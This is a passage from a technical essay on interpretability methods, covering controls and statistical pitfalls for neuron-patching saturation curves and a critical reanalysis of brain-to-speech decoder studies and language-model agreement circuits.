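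Cross-fitting recovers some of the loss. The researcher divides the inputs into five folds, ranks the neurons on four, draws the curve on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has supplied one curve. The average of the five curves uses every input, but no input affects the ranking used for its own curve. This takes no extra single-neuron patches, because the researcher can measure each neuron's effect on each input once and average over different folds. The five rankings will differ slightly, so the result describes the ranking procedure rather than one particular list of neurons.

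The additive prediction also has to be computed on the held-out inputs. Suppose a researcher ranks the neurons on all inputs, draws the curve on new inputs, and computes the prediction from the ranking inputs. In the table, the measured height is then 144σ and the predicted height is 289σ. Redundancy would seem to have removed half of the effect, even though the effects add exactly.

Inputs that share content belong in the same fold. The recordings used by Maghsoudi and colleagues contain every sentence twice in each speech condition. If one copy is in the ranking set and the other is held out, chance effects specific to that sentence carry over to the held-out results. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) kept all paraphrases of a fact in one fold for this reason in *NeuroActiSep*, a study of neurons associated with false answers.

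Splitting the inputs removes the bias only if the held-out measurements are unbiased, which *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) calls a very strong assumption in its own setting. Exact patching meets this condition, but attribution patching doesn't, because its errors tend to recur across prompts within a task. If it overestimates a neuron's effect on the ranking inputs, it will probably do so on the held-out inputs too.

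With few inputs, a researcher can instead estimate the bias by resampling and subtract it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) did this for language model leaderboards and tested the correction over 200 random splits of the tasks, selecting on one half and evaluating on the other. The correction reduced the selection error substantially, by about half at positions two to five. *Valuing Winners* found that such corrections can overshoot when options are nearly tied. It also found that correcting or splitting can do more harm than good when one option is clearly the best, because both add variability.

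Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, used three separate sets of questions to find influential neurons in medical language models. They shortlisted candidates on the first set, then used the second to keep only those whose effect was more than two standard deviations above the average for random neurons. They measured the remaining neurons on a third set of 500 fresh questions, because selecting neurons by a threshold inflates their measured effect on the questions used to select them. In the general-purpose models from which the medical ones derive, between 9 and 31 neurons passed the threshold, but on the fresh questions their effects exceeded those of random neurons by at most about a quarter of the standard deviation between questions.

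Shreyas and colleagues also calculated how many neurons would pass their threshold by chance. A neuron with no effect has a 2.3% chance of passing, so about 12 of 512 candidates would pass even if none mattered. In MedGemma, a medical model, 66 neurons passed, so up to 18% of them could be false discoveries.

### Confidence bands

Each held-out input has its own curve, and a confidence band shows how much the average curve would vary with a different sample of inputs. To compute the band, a researcher can draw *N* inputs with replacement, average their curves, repeat this about a thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the averages at each *k*. When several inputs share a sentence or a fact, the researcher should draw whole groups instead of separate inputs.

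The rankings have to stay fixed during this resampling. If the researcher reranks the neurons on each resample and evaluates them on the same resample, the noise enters twice. In the layer without true effects, the resulting band would be centred on 289σ at *k* = 256, which is worse than the original false peak.

A 95% band of this kind applies to each *k* separately, so there is less than a 95% chance that it contains the whole true curve. For a claim about the peak, the researcher can record the peak's location in each resampled curve and report the range. Repeating the analysis with different random folds shows how much the result depends on the split, but it adds no new inputs, so it doesn't justify a narrower band.

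### Random sets of neurons

The random-k control applies the same intervention to *k* neurons chosen at random, to test whether any set of that size would have the same effect. Layers differ in how strongly they affect the output, so the random set should contain the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. Otherwise the comparison may only show that the selected neurons come from influential layers. If the curve covers a single layer, the sets match automatically.

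A single random set is rarely enough. Suppose one neuron out of 512 carries the whole effect. A random set of 12 includes it only 2.3% of the time, so one draw will almost certainly show nothing, whereas 250 draws should include about six sets with the full effect. The number of draws also limits the strength of the evidence. A randomly chosen set would outperform all of *R* other random sets with probability 1/(*R* + 1), so reaching the conventional 5% level takes at least 19 draws.

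*NeuroActiSep* shows how informative it can be to draw many random sets of neurons. It ranks MLP neurons by how differently they behave just before false answers and just before true ones. A classifier then uses the activations of the top neurons to predict false answers. This method reads activations without changing them, and the paper states that it does not establish a causal role for the neurons. For each of seven set sizes from 4 to 256, the study drew 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer.

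On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selected neurons outperformed the random average at every size in all three models, most clearly at the smallest sizes. On TruthfulQA, which concerns common misconceptions, the advantage disappeared above 64 neurons in Mistral-7B and above 128 in Llama-3-8B, and the selected neurons had no advantage at any size in Qwen2.5-7B.

When the sets contained several thousand neurons, random sets did slightly better than selected ones. On the questions used for selection, 50 random draws from all layers gave average scores of 0.829, 0.753 and 0.768 in the three models, compared with 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 for the top-ranked neurons. (A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The lowest-ranked neurons scored between 0.507 and 0.520, so the ranking would have looked essential if Derogar Odolou and colleagues had compared the top-ranked neurons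 only with these.

Large random sets of neurons also do well on a saturation curve, because any two sets of *k* neurons share most of their members as *k* approaches the layer size *D*, and they are identical at *k* = *D*. The random control is therefore most useful when *k* is small.

#### Stronger comparisons

Most randomly chosen neurons are unremarkable, so any set chosen for large activations or large weights can easily beat them. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) used several controls to address this in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They counted every row or column of a transformer's attention and MLP weight matrices as a neuron, and gave the name "keystone neurons" to those among the most active on four very different prompts. They found 90 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 0.0072% of its neurons.

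The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on a general-knowledge test (MMLU) and a mathematics test (MATH-500) after setting equal numbers of neurons to zero in each model:

| Neurons set to zero | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 74.5 | 68.8 |
| Large weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 45.2 | 10.8 |
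| Keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Qwen, removing neurons with large weights did far more damage than removing random ones, so comparing the keystone neurons only with random ones would have exaggerated how unusual they are. The keystone neurons still stand out from both groups. Ji and colleagues also removed random neurons from one type of weight matrix at a time, which left Llama's MMLU accuracy between 70.2% and 71.8%. They had to remove about 144,000 random neurons to bring accuracy to zero on all four of their tests, 1,600 times as many as with keystone neurons.

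Guessing on a four-option test such as MMLU would give about 25% accuracy, so a score of exactly zero suggests that the model had stopped producing usable answers, not that it had lost particular knowledge. All the controls in the table compare amounts of damage, so they can't show what information, if any, the neurons carried.

The control should also match the intervention. When Shreyas and colleagues altered one neuron at a time, they compared their neurons with an equal number of random ones, but did not match the layers. When they replaced the activations of whole groups with averages, accuracy fell by 6 to 28 percentage points. They ran no random control for this second test, so some of that loss might have occurred with any group of the same size.

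### Content-matched controls

The twelve neurons in Yavuz's capital-city experiment passed the random control but showed no sign of carrying the content of the question. Each of the ten questions offered two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", and the metric was the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other. He chose the neurons from two layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, by measuring the effect of setting them to zero.

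Zeroing all twelve neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, whereas zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options. On ten held-out questions, zeroing the group reduced the preference by 24%, whereas zeroing random neurons increased it by about 1%.

Copying in the neurons' values from a question about another country changed the preference for Paris by at most about 1%, whether or not the two questions had the same correct letter. The preference should have fallen if the neurons helped to identify Paris as the answer. Replacing the activations with their average over other questions had no effect.

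The neurons have nearly the same value on every question, so zeroing them removes a constant the model relies on. Suppose a neuron's value is always about 2.5, and later layers multiply the evidence for each answer by it. Setting the neuron to zero then removes the model's preference between answers on every question, but copying in its value from another question changes almost nothing. The neuron is necessary, but its value doesn't distinguish one answer from another. Comparing against randomly chosen neurons can't reveal this, because most of them are neither necessary nor informative.

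A content-matched control overwrites the same neurons with activations from inputs of the same kind but with different content. It can only detect content that varies between those inputs. Yavuz's neurons might still carry the information that the prompt has two options or asks about a capital, because every question he used did both. The researcher therefore has to decide which content to test for and choose replacement inputs that differ in it.

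The content control adds a second saturation curve. At each *k*, the researcher patches the same neurons from the matching source run for the first curve, and from several source runs with other content for the second. The gap between the curves measures how much of the effect depends on the right content. In the brain-to-speech decoder, the second curve would use other sentences spoken aloud. If it rose as high as the first, the neurons would be supplying something common to all speech aloud, such as the typical balance between high and low frequencies, rather than the sounds of a particular sentence.

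In Yavuz's two-fact questions, activations from an unrelated question had roughly half the effect of the matching ones. It also helps to plot the two logits behind the metric separately. Patching in the matching activations raised the intermediate answer's logit about as much as it lowered the correct answer's. When he instead selected twelve neurons by the effect of zeroing them, then zeroed all twelve, the intermediate answer's logit rose by 2.7 (only 0.5 in Qwen3-1.7B) and the correct answer's fell by 5.4. Both interventions move the difference between the logits in the same direction, but zeroing works mainly by lowering the correct answer's logit.

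The evidence on content is less complete for the keystone neurons. Ji and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation in Llama with its nonzero average over the prompts used to find these neurons, and accuracy still fell to zero. Unlike Yavuz's twelve neurons, these can't work by holding one steady value. But holding a neuron constant over an entire answer is itself unnatural, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy fell because content was lost or because the model was disrupted. A closer test would copy the neurons' activations token by token from another prompt.

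### Mixtures that the network never produces

Between the two ends of the curve, *k*(*D* − *k*) pairs of neurons combine values from different runs. For 512 neurons, this number is 6,000 at *k* = 12 and peaks at 65,536, about half of all pairs, at *k* = 256. Any effect of unnatural combinations therefore appears only between the two ends.

Combining patched and unpatched neurons can by itself produce a peak in the curve. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, 0) in the source run and (0, 1) in the target run, and exactly one of them is active on every natural input. A later unit outputs the amount by which their sum exceeds 1, which is zero in both runs. Patching only the first neuron gives (1, 1), so the later unit outputs 1. Patching both gives (1, 0), and the output returns to zero. The curve therefore peaks when one neuron is patched, although the later unit never produces this output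 on natural inputs.

An unnatural combination can also credit the wrong neuron with the source run's behaviour. Grant and colleagues consider four neurons with the output

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄,

where the network's decision depends on the sign of *y*. On natural inputs *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal, so they cancel and the other two neurons determine the decision. Let the target run be (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives *y* = 1, and the source run be (3, 3, −1, −1), which gives *y* = −1. Patching *h*₂ alone gives *y* = −1 and flips the decision.

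A saturation curve would rank *h*₂ first and credit it with the entire whole-layer effect of −2. Adding *h*₃ and *h*₄ takes the effect to −4, and adding *h*₁ brings it back to −2. The effects add exactly, so the additive prediction does not reveal that the natural mechanism uses only *h*₃ and *h*₄. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks, but the example shows that unnatural combinations can mislead even when everything after the patched layer is linear, as it is after the decoder's recurrent layer. A later unit that switches on only for mixtures, however, requires a nonlinearity.

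Grant and colleagues measured the effects of three methods that change activations along chosen directions instead of one neuron at a time. The first adds the average difference between two conditions. The second passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds them from a small number of features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns directions and swaps the activity along them between runs. In language models, all three moved activations away from their natural distribution by more than natural samples differed from each other. Grant and colleagues did not measure this for neuron patching, where they rely on their geometric proof.

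A departure from natural activations may affect a conclusion about the intermediate steps even if it leaves the output unchanged. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting departures that later layers might respond to, and repeating an intervention in many contexts, because a change with no visible effect in one context may alter the output in another. They also suggest looking for units that are inactive on natural inputs but become active after a patch, and moving patched activations back towards natural ones.

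Some of this also applies to saturation curves. A researcher can measure the distance from each mixed activation vector to the nearest natural ones, plot it against *k*, and count the later units that are active only after patching. Moving the mixed vector back towards natural activity is harder to justify, because it would change neurons outside the top-k set. For DAS, Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the intended content. On an artificial task, the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without loss of accuracy. Plain neuron patching can't use this penalty because it involves no training.

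A more direct test is to mix two runs that should be interchangeable, such as two recordings of the same sentence in the same speech condition. The whole-layer effect should then be small on average. If the score drops at intermediate *k* and recovers at *k* = *D*, the drop measures the harm from mixing. It may underestimate the harm in the main experiment, where the two runs differ more.

### A protocol

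A careful study could combine these checks as follows:

1. Before looking at any curve, fix the layer, the metric, the direction of patching, the values of *k* and the rule for ranking.
2. Divide the inputs into folds, keeping repeats and paraphrases together.
3. Rank the neurons without the held-out fold, then draw the curve on that fold with exact patches. Average over the folds.
4. Plot the additive prediction from the held-out single effects on the same axes, and report the source-run and target-run scores and the largest single-neuron effect.
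5. Add a confidence band by resampling whole groups of inputs with the rankings fixed.
6. At each *k*, patch at least 100 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer, and show their spread as well as their average. Include a comparison with neurons that have large activations or weights.
7. Patch the same top-k sets from several inputs of the same kind with different content.
8. Mix pairs of interchangeable runs to measure disruption, and report how far the mixed activations are from natural ones.

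For the decoder's recurrent layer, with 200 samples and ten values of *k* that double from 1 to 512, the ranking and the curve need 104,400 passes. Using five replacement inputs per sample adds 10,000. The random sets need the most passes, 180,000 for 100 sets at each of the nine sizes below 512. Testing each random set on 20 samples instead of 200 would reduce this to 18,000 but make the estimates for each set noisier.

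## The brain-to-speech experiments

People who have lost the ability to speak need decoders that work on silent speech, but brain activity during silent speech is weaker, noisier and harder to collect than activity during speech aloud. Recordings of speech aloud might help a decoder of silent speech, and in February 2026 Maghsoudi and Mishra used patching to look for the parts of a decoder that could benefit. In September, Maghsoudi and colleagues, now including Sanghamitra Dutta, kept the neuron experiments, described the set-up more precisely and added a comparison between sources. The two papers, which gave the saturation curve its name, both conclude that small groups of neurons carry the benefit and that patching too many neurons interferes with it.

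### One participant and three modes of speech

The recordings come from *VocalMind* (2025), a public dataset of Mandarin speech with over an hour of signals from electrodes inside the brain. The patching experiments use 100 sentences from one participant, who produced each twice in each of three modes: vocalised (spoken aloud), mimed (mouthed without sound) and imagined. That makes 200 samples per mode.

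All three modes share one true spectrogram for each sentence, which comes from the vocalised recording because mimed and imagined speech make no sound. This gives vocalised brain activity an advantage as a source, because it happened at the same time as the sound the decoder has to predict. In the other modes, the participant may have gone through the sentence faster or slower.

The decoder's 64 convolutional filters each cover four time points and move forward four at a time, which cuts the number of time steps to about a quarter. Three stacked recurrent layers follow, and the experiments patch the output of the last one.

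For each source-target pair in the September paper, a decoder trained only on the target mode processes both recordings. If the source is vocalised and the target is mimed, for example, the decoder has been trained only on mimed speech. Maghsoudi and colleagues divide the 200 samples into six folds and patch only samples that the decoder did not see in training. They don't say whether the two recordings of a sentence stay in the same fold.

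### The measured curves

No single neuron stood out in either layer. The effects averaged around 0.0001 and varied more in the convolutional layer. Patching the top-ranked neurons together produced the saturation curves, which Maghsoudi and colleagues describe by their shape. Neither paper gives the height of a peak or the value of *k* at which it occurs.

By the end-point identity, the right-hand end of each curve corresponds to the target-trained decoder's score on source-mode input. The nearest evidence on these scores is in *Relating the Neural Representations of Vocalized, Mimed, and Imagined Speech* (2026), where Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma trained networks of the same design on each mode and tested each network on all three. They measured the correlation between the true and predicted loudness over time, so the comparison with the patching experiments is only approximate.

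| Source and target | Saturation curve | Target-trained network on source-mode input, compared with its own mode |
|---|---|---|
| Vocalised to mimed | Large gain, then a fall | Close (*d* = 0.16) |
| Vocalised to imagined | Large gain, then a fall | No significant difference (*d* = 0.04) |
| Imagined to mimed | Modest gain, then a fall | Lower |
| Mimed to imagined | Little gain | Lower (*d* = 0.29) |
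| Mimed to vocalised | No gain | Lower |
| Imagined to vocalised | No gain | Lower |

Here *d* is the difference between the means in standard deviations. The largest gains are in the two pairs for which switching completely to the source mode would reduce the decoder's performance little or not at all. The curves for those pairs should end close to where they started, so they have to lose almost everything they gained. A fall after the peak then partly results from testing a decoder on a mode it was not trained on.

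February attributes the missing gain with vocalised targets to the decoder already being close to its best on vocalised speech, but the mismatch between training and input would have the same result. Fewer than half of the single-neuron effects were positive for these targets, but any positive effects should make an additive curve rise at first. If the measured curves never rise, the positive effects must be tiny or must not add up.

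### Why an early peak needs an interaction

If effects added, a poor match between decoder and source would show up as many neurons with negative effects. But when the source was vocalised and the target was mimed, 94% of the effects in the recurrent layer were positive, so the additive prediction would peak at about *k* = 481 of 512.

The observed peak is probably much earlier. For mimed and imagined targets, Maghsoudi and colleagues report that the convolutional curves generally peak at larger *k* than the recurrent ones. The convolutional layer has only 64 neurons, so the recurrent peaks must generally lie below *k* = 64. Most of the hundreds of neurons after that point help when patched alone, but the score falls as they are added to the set.

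Maghsoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to interference. But only a linear layer follows the recurrent layer, so for the recurrent layer the interaction must come from the correlation score. Overshoot is one simple way this could happen.

Suppose that the decoder's prediction for a mimed sentence is the true spectrogram plus an error of equal size that is uncorrelated with it. The PCC is then 1/√2, or 0.71. Suppose also that patching any of the 32 top-ranked neurons removes 1/32 of the error, and that patching any of the other 480 removes 1/480 of it. These numbers give the following curve:

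| Neurons patched | Error remaining | PCC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.71 |
| Top 16 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Top 32 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Top 272 | −0.5 | 0.89 |
| All 512 | −1 | 0.71 |

Every neuron improves the score on its own, by 0.011 each for the top 32 and 0.0007 each for the rest. The additive prediction therefore rises to 0.71 above the starting score, which is impossible because the PCC starts at 0.71 and cannot exceed 1. The measured curve peaks at *k* = 32 and then falls back to its starting point because the later neurons keep correcting an error that is already gone.

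Patching either the 32 top-ranked neurons in this layer or just the other 480 would remove the whole error. The early peak therefore shows only how quickly patching the top-ranked neurons reaches the full benefit, not that the layer has a compact subset of 32 neurons and 480 others that interfere, which is the usual reading. A researcher could test for this by leaving out the top-ranked neurons and drawing the curve for the rest.

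Interpolation can also test for overshoot, by moving all the neurons part of the way from their target values to their source values instead of switching them one by one. In the example, moving every neuron halfway also removes the error exactly, so a peak at the halfway point would suggest overshoot. Maghsoudi and Mishra interpolated whole layers in steps of a quarter and report that the score changed smoothly and steadily from one mode to the other. This would be evidence against overshoot if they had used the same decoders as for the neuron curves, but their whole-layer scores suggest that they didn't.

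Interference in the ordinary sense is still possible in the convolutional layer, because three nonlinear recurrent layers process the mixture of source and target activity. If the average single-neuron effect were exactly 0.0001 in both layers, adding the effects would predict a final value of about 0.006 for 64 neurons and 0.05 for 512. The measured curves for a given pair end at the same height, so the effects could not be additive in both layers.

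### Ranking and random neurons

Neither paper describes a separate set of samples for ranking the neurons. The September samples are held out from the decoder's training, but the ranking can still favour neurons that did well by chance on those samples. Maghsoudi and colleagues average each neuron's effect across samples but don't say whether they do so within each fold. Six-fold cross-validation ordinarily trains six separate decoders, and neuron 17 in one may be unrelated to neuron 17 in another. Averaging by neuron number across all folds could therefore mix unrelated neurons. Ranking within a fold avoids this but uses only about 33 samples, so the random errors in the means are about 2.4 times as large as with 200.

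Selection on noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If no neuron had a real effect, selection would produce a peak near the middle of the recurrent layer, around *k* = 256. It should also raise the curves for vocalised targets, where neurons were ranked the same way but there was no gain. That lack of gain limits how much of the large gain for mimed targets can be due to selection, unless single-neuron effects vary much less between samples for vocalised targets.

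A random-k control would help to interpret the gain. If most recurrent neurons help a little, many random sets of 30 might help too, so the curve would need to show how much better the top 30 are. The neuron curves in both papers lack this comparison. The February paper has a random-k control, but for a different experiment. Maghsoudi and Mishra split the most effective block of 16 convolutional channels into smaller groups and patched these in order of their benefit. The ranked groups always did better than random ones. That supports the ranking of channel groups for transfer from vocalised to imagined speech, but it isn't evidence about the 512 recurrent neurons.

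Neither paper patches in vocalised activity from a different sentence, so the gain may come from general properties of speech aloud rather than from information about the sentence. Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma found that a network's output can correlate with the true speech well above chance even when it is hard to tell which sentence the output came from. They ranked all the candidate sentences by similarity to the network's output and measured how far above chance the correct one ranked. The network trained and tested on vocalised speech scored 0.59, and the one trained and tested on mimed speech scored 0.06. The network trained on mimed speech rose to 0.14 when given vocalised input, so vocalised activity may add some information about the sentence, but a gain in PCC alone can't establish that.

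### The whole-layer score of 0.954

The February paper gives a score of 0.954 for patching a whole vocalised layer into an imagined or mimed run. This doesn't fit its score of 0.752 for ordinary decoding of vocalised speech, because the decoder that received the patches must score 0.954 on vocalised input.

Both cases probably used the same decoder, since two decoders trained on different modes would be unlikely to agree to three decimal places. Other figures in the paper support this. Maghsoudi and Mishra patched the early, middle and late thirds of the recurrent output separately. Each third affects only its own part of the spectrogram, so the three effects should nearly add up to the whole-layer effect. If the same decoder scores 0.954 on vocalised input and 0.177 on imagined input (the score after patching a whole imagined layer into a vocalised run), the whole-layer effect is 0.777.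 Copying vocalised thirds into the imagined run gives gains that sum to 0.748, and copying imagined thirds into the vocalised run gives losses that sum to 0.784, both within 4% of 0.777.

One decoder with scores of 0.954 and 0.177 accounts for these experiments, and the obvious candidate is a decoder trained on vocalised speech. It could have reached 0.954 if the patching used recordings from its own training set, while 0.752 was the average over held-out folds. A different training run or a different selection of recordings would also explain the gap. The paper doesn't describe the decoder or the samples used for patching in enough detail to decide between these explanations.

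Whatever the cause, the neuron curves must come from other runs, because a curve from imagined to vocalised activity in this decoder would end 0.777 above its start, whereas the gains in the neuron curves disappear again. The 0.954 is therefore not evidence that the neuron curves show the start of a recovery that the whole layer completes, and we can't use it to check their rise and fall.

The same decoder also shows how the effect is spread over the convolutional channels. The first row below follows from the end-point identity, and the other rows give scores from the February paper.

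| Channels patched | Vocalised activity into imagined run | Imagined activity into vocalised run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 0.954 |
| First 16 | 0.576 | 0.940 |
| Second 16 | 0.535 | 0.935 |
| Third 16 | 0.659 | 0.932 |
| Fourth 16 | 0.503 | 0.934 |
| All 64 | 0.954 | 0.177 |

Each quarter of the channels raises the imagined score by 0.33 to 0.48, and the four gains sum to twice the whole-layer effect. Replacing any one quarter in the vocalised run lowers the score by at most 0.022, and the four losses sum to a tenth of the whole-layer effect. Redundant parts would produce this pattern, although some of it comes from the PCC scale, which compresses differences near the top.

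Maghsoudi and Mishra single out the third block as a compact subspace that mediates transfer. It contributes the most of the four blocks, but the weakest still contributes two thirds as much. They also kept vocalised activity in the third block and filled the other 48 channels from an unrelated example. This scored 0.666, compared with 0.564 for a randomly chosen block of 16 and 0.954 for the full layer. Using the third block instead of a random one therefore raised the score by 0.10, and keeping the remaining channels as well raised it by another 0.29. In the opposite direction, keeping imagined activity in the chosen block scored 0.575, the same as the random block.

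The evidence for a bottleneck in time is even weaker. Maghsoudi and Mishra found the largest gains from an early-to-middle window covering a quarter of the recurrent sequence, but in the coarser test the three thirds contributed nearly equally (0.273, 0.250 and 0.225).

### Winner neurons

A small set of neurons might still matter if the same ones help on many sentences. To check this, both papers find the neuron that helps each sample most, called the winner, and count how often each neuron wins. The February paper gives the full results for 200 samples per pair. In the table, top-five coverage is the share of samples won by the five most frequent winners.

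| Source and target | Convolutional: different winners | Convolutional: top-five coverage | Recurrent: different winners | Recurrent: top-five coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocalised to mimed | 96 | 13.0% | 69 | 35.0% |
| Imagined to mimed | 101 | 12.5% | 83 | 27.5% |
| Vocalised to imagined | 108 | 13.5% | 116 | 17.5% |
| Mimed to imagined | 120 | 10.0% | 129 | 14.5% |
| Mimed to vocalised | 108 | 11.0% | 108 | 14.5% |
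| Imagined to vocalised | 118 | 9.5% | 118 | 11.0% |

Reuse is strongest in the recurrent layer when the target is mimed speech. From vocalised to mimed speech, one neuron wins 9% of the samples and five neurons win 35%. The September paper also reports 69 winners and 35%, so the two analyses probably use the same runs.

Maghsoudi and colleagues report significantly more reuse in the recurrent layer than in the convolutional one (*p* < 0.05). Top-five coverage is also higher in the recurrent layer for all six pairs. The recurrent layer has fewer different winners for only two pairs, the same number for two and more for two. But it has eight times as many neurons to choose from, so an equal number of winners still represents more reuse relative to chance.

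The convolutional counts can't be right, because they give 96 to 120 different winners for a layer of 64 neurons. This is unlikely to be a misprint, because the paper's entropy figures, which measure how evenly the wins are spread, are also too high. With 64 possible winners, entropy can't exceed 6 bits, the value when all of them win equally often, but the six reported values lie between 6.34 and 6.73.

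Counting winners separately in each fold would explain both figures. If each fold has its own decoder, there are 6 × 64 = 384 convolutional neurons in total, and neuron 5 in one decoder is a different neuron from neuron 5 in another. Choosing a winner at random for every sample would then give about 157 different winners, so 96 to 120 would indicate moderate reuse. These runs may instead have used a decoder with a wider convolutional layer than the one described. Neither paper mentions the discrepancy or explains how winners were counted across folds.

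Whether the counts are by fold also affects how to interpret the recurrent results. If they are, random choice would give about 194 recurrent winners instead of 166. The most frequent winner from vocalised to mimed speech would have all 18 of its wins within one fold of about 33 samples. Winning on more than half of the samples its decoder processed would be much stronger evidence of a recurring neuron than winning on 9% of 200.

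However, a neuron can win often without helping much on average. A neuron with strong connections to the output may help a lot on some sentences and do equal harm on others. It will often win, but its mean effect may be zero and it may rank low on the saturation curve. The neurons that win most often can therefore differ from the top-k set.

### Overlap between source modes

The September paper also asks whether different sources rely on the same neurons. For one target mode, Maghsoudi and colleagues rank the neurons by number of wins for each of the two possible sources, take the top *k* from each list and calculate the Jaccard similarity:

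*J*(*k*) = number of neurons in both sets / number of neurons in at least one.

The chance level is the similarity of two random sets of *k* neurons, drawn 1,000 times. In the recurrent layer, the observed similarity settled around 0.3 to 0.4, roughly five to eight times the chance level. For mimed targets, it reached about 0.8 at small *k* before settling between 0.4 and 0.6. In the convolutional layer, it was at or below chance for every target.

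Two sets of 50 recurrent neurons with a similarity of 0.35 share about 26 neurons, whereas random sets would share about five. Maghsoudi and colleagues take this overlap to mean that the source modes partly converge on the same recurrent neurons. They suggest training decoders that share the later stage across modes and adapt only the early stage to each mode.

Some overlap would arise even if the sources had nothing in common, because both lists come from patches into the same target runs. If a neuron's value in the target run is 2 and a value near 0 would give a better spectrogram, then source values of 0.5 and −0.3 both help. The neuron may make both lists only because its original value was bad. Patching in activity from unrelated sentences and measuring the overlap with the resulting list would show how much similarity comes from the shared target alone.

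The ranking also becomes uninformative at large *k*. From vocalised to mimed speech, only 69 recurrent neurons won, so every neuron ranked after the 69th has zero wins. The tie-breaking rule uses the average size of a neuron's wins, which is undefined for a neuron that never won. If the software then left those neurons in numerical order for both sources, the resulting agreement between the two lists would be meaningless.

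The convolutional result depends on how the winners were counted. Two random sets of 20 neurons have an expected similarity of about 0.19 when drawn from 64 neurons, but only 0.03 when drawn from 384. If the observed sets treat each fold's neurons separately while the random sets come from a layer of 64, the chance level is about seven times too high. An overlap reported as "at or below chance" could then be well above it, and the early stage might share neurons between sources. The same mistake in the recurrent layer would make its overlap look smaller than it is, so the contrast between the two layers is less certain than the finding that the same neurons keep winning in the recurrent layer.

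## Curves measured in language models

Researchers who study language models usually draw a faithfulness curve, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when they leave the top-ranked neurons running and ablate all the others. For a completeness curve, they ablate the top-ranked neurons and leave the others running. They rarely draw a saturation curve in the form used for the brain-to-speech decoder.

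### Faithfulness and completeness

Let *V* be the set of all neurons under study and *S*ₖ the top *k* of them. Let *m*(*S*) be the average metric when the neurons in *S* run normally and every other neuron in *V* is fixed at its average value. The two scores are

faithfulness(*k*) = [*m*(*S*ₖ) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(*V*) − *m*(none)]

completeness(*k*) = [*m*(*V* without *S*ₖ) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(*V*) − *m*(none)].

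Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 1 with every neuron in *V* ablated. If it is 3.7 when only the top *k* neurons in *V* run, faithfulness is 0.9. If it is 1.3 when only the other neurons in *V* run, completeness is 0.1. Confusingly, a set is complete when its completeness score is close to 0, meaning little of the behaviour survives without it.

If the effects of the set and the remaining neurons are additive, faithfulness and completeness sum to 1. The interaction between the two groups of neurons, as a share of the total effect, is 1 − faithfulness − completeness. In the toy network that outputs the larger of two values, keeping either neuron alone is enough, so both scores are 1 at *k* = 1 and the interaction is −1. In the network that outputs the smaller value, both scores are 0 and the interaction is +1. Neither curve alone can distinguish such cases from additive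 ones.

Patching *k* neurons into another run measures the difference between two particular prompts, while faithfulness measures everything that varies around the average. Within a single layer, the two procedures are otherwise the same, because keeping *k* neurons and replacing the rest with their averages is equivalent to copying *k* normal values into a run with the whole layer at its average.

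Patching and faithfulness curves can also differ when the neurons span several layers. Suppose neuron A in layer 5 detects whether a noun is plural, neuron B in layer 20 depends entirely on A, and the output depends entirely on B. Patching B alone has the full effect, because patching sets B's value directly. Keeping B alone preserves nothing, because B then computes its value from an ablated A. The patching curve therefore saturates at *k* = 1 and the faithfulness curve at *k* = 2. For a chain of ten such neurons, one per layer, the patching curve would still saturate at *k* = 1, but the faithfulness curve would saturate at *k* = 10.

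Faithfulness sets usually span many layers, so they don't directly show whether a few neurons carry one layer's contribution. A set of 200 neurons in a 32-layer model averages about six per layer, but a given layer might contain none of them or fifty. If *V* contains only MLP neurons, the attention heads stay intact in every condition. A score of 1 then means only that the set accounts for the MLP layers' contribution to the behaviour.

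The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of ranking methods, summarises a faithfulness curve with two numbers. The first is the area under the curve, with *k* expressed as a share of the network. The second is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, so overshoot counts as error. The area under the curve is 0.78 for the invented layer A and 1.08 for the invented layer C, which scores better because its harmful neurons come last. The area between the curve and the line is 0.22 for A and 0.34 for C, so A scores better on this measure, where lower is better.

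### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues drew both curves for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on four kinds of unfinished sentence. The sentences come in pairs in which one noun is singular in one sentence and plural in the other, which changes the correct verb.

| Original sentence | Verb | Changed sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
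| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

The metric is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form. For each of the four kinds of sentence, 300 pairs were used to rank the neurons by RelP, the gradient method that treats certain nonlinear steps as constants. Faithfulness and completeness were then measured on 40 held-out pairs, and the curves were averaged over the four kinds. With about 200 MLP neurons, faithfulness was close to 1 and completeness was close to 0.

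The results on held-out pairs rule out the possibility that the neurons were selected because of noise. If a second group of neurons could take over agreement, ablating the 200 would leave much of the behaviour intact and completeness would stay high. Scores near 1 and 0 leave little room for a net interaction between the 200 and the other neurons, although individual interactions could still cancel out.

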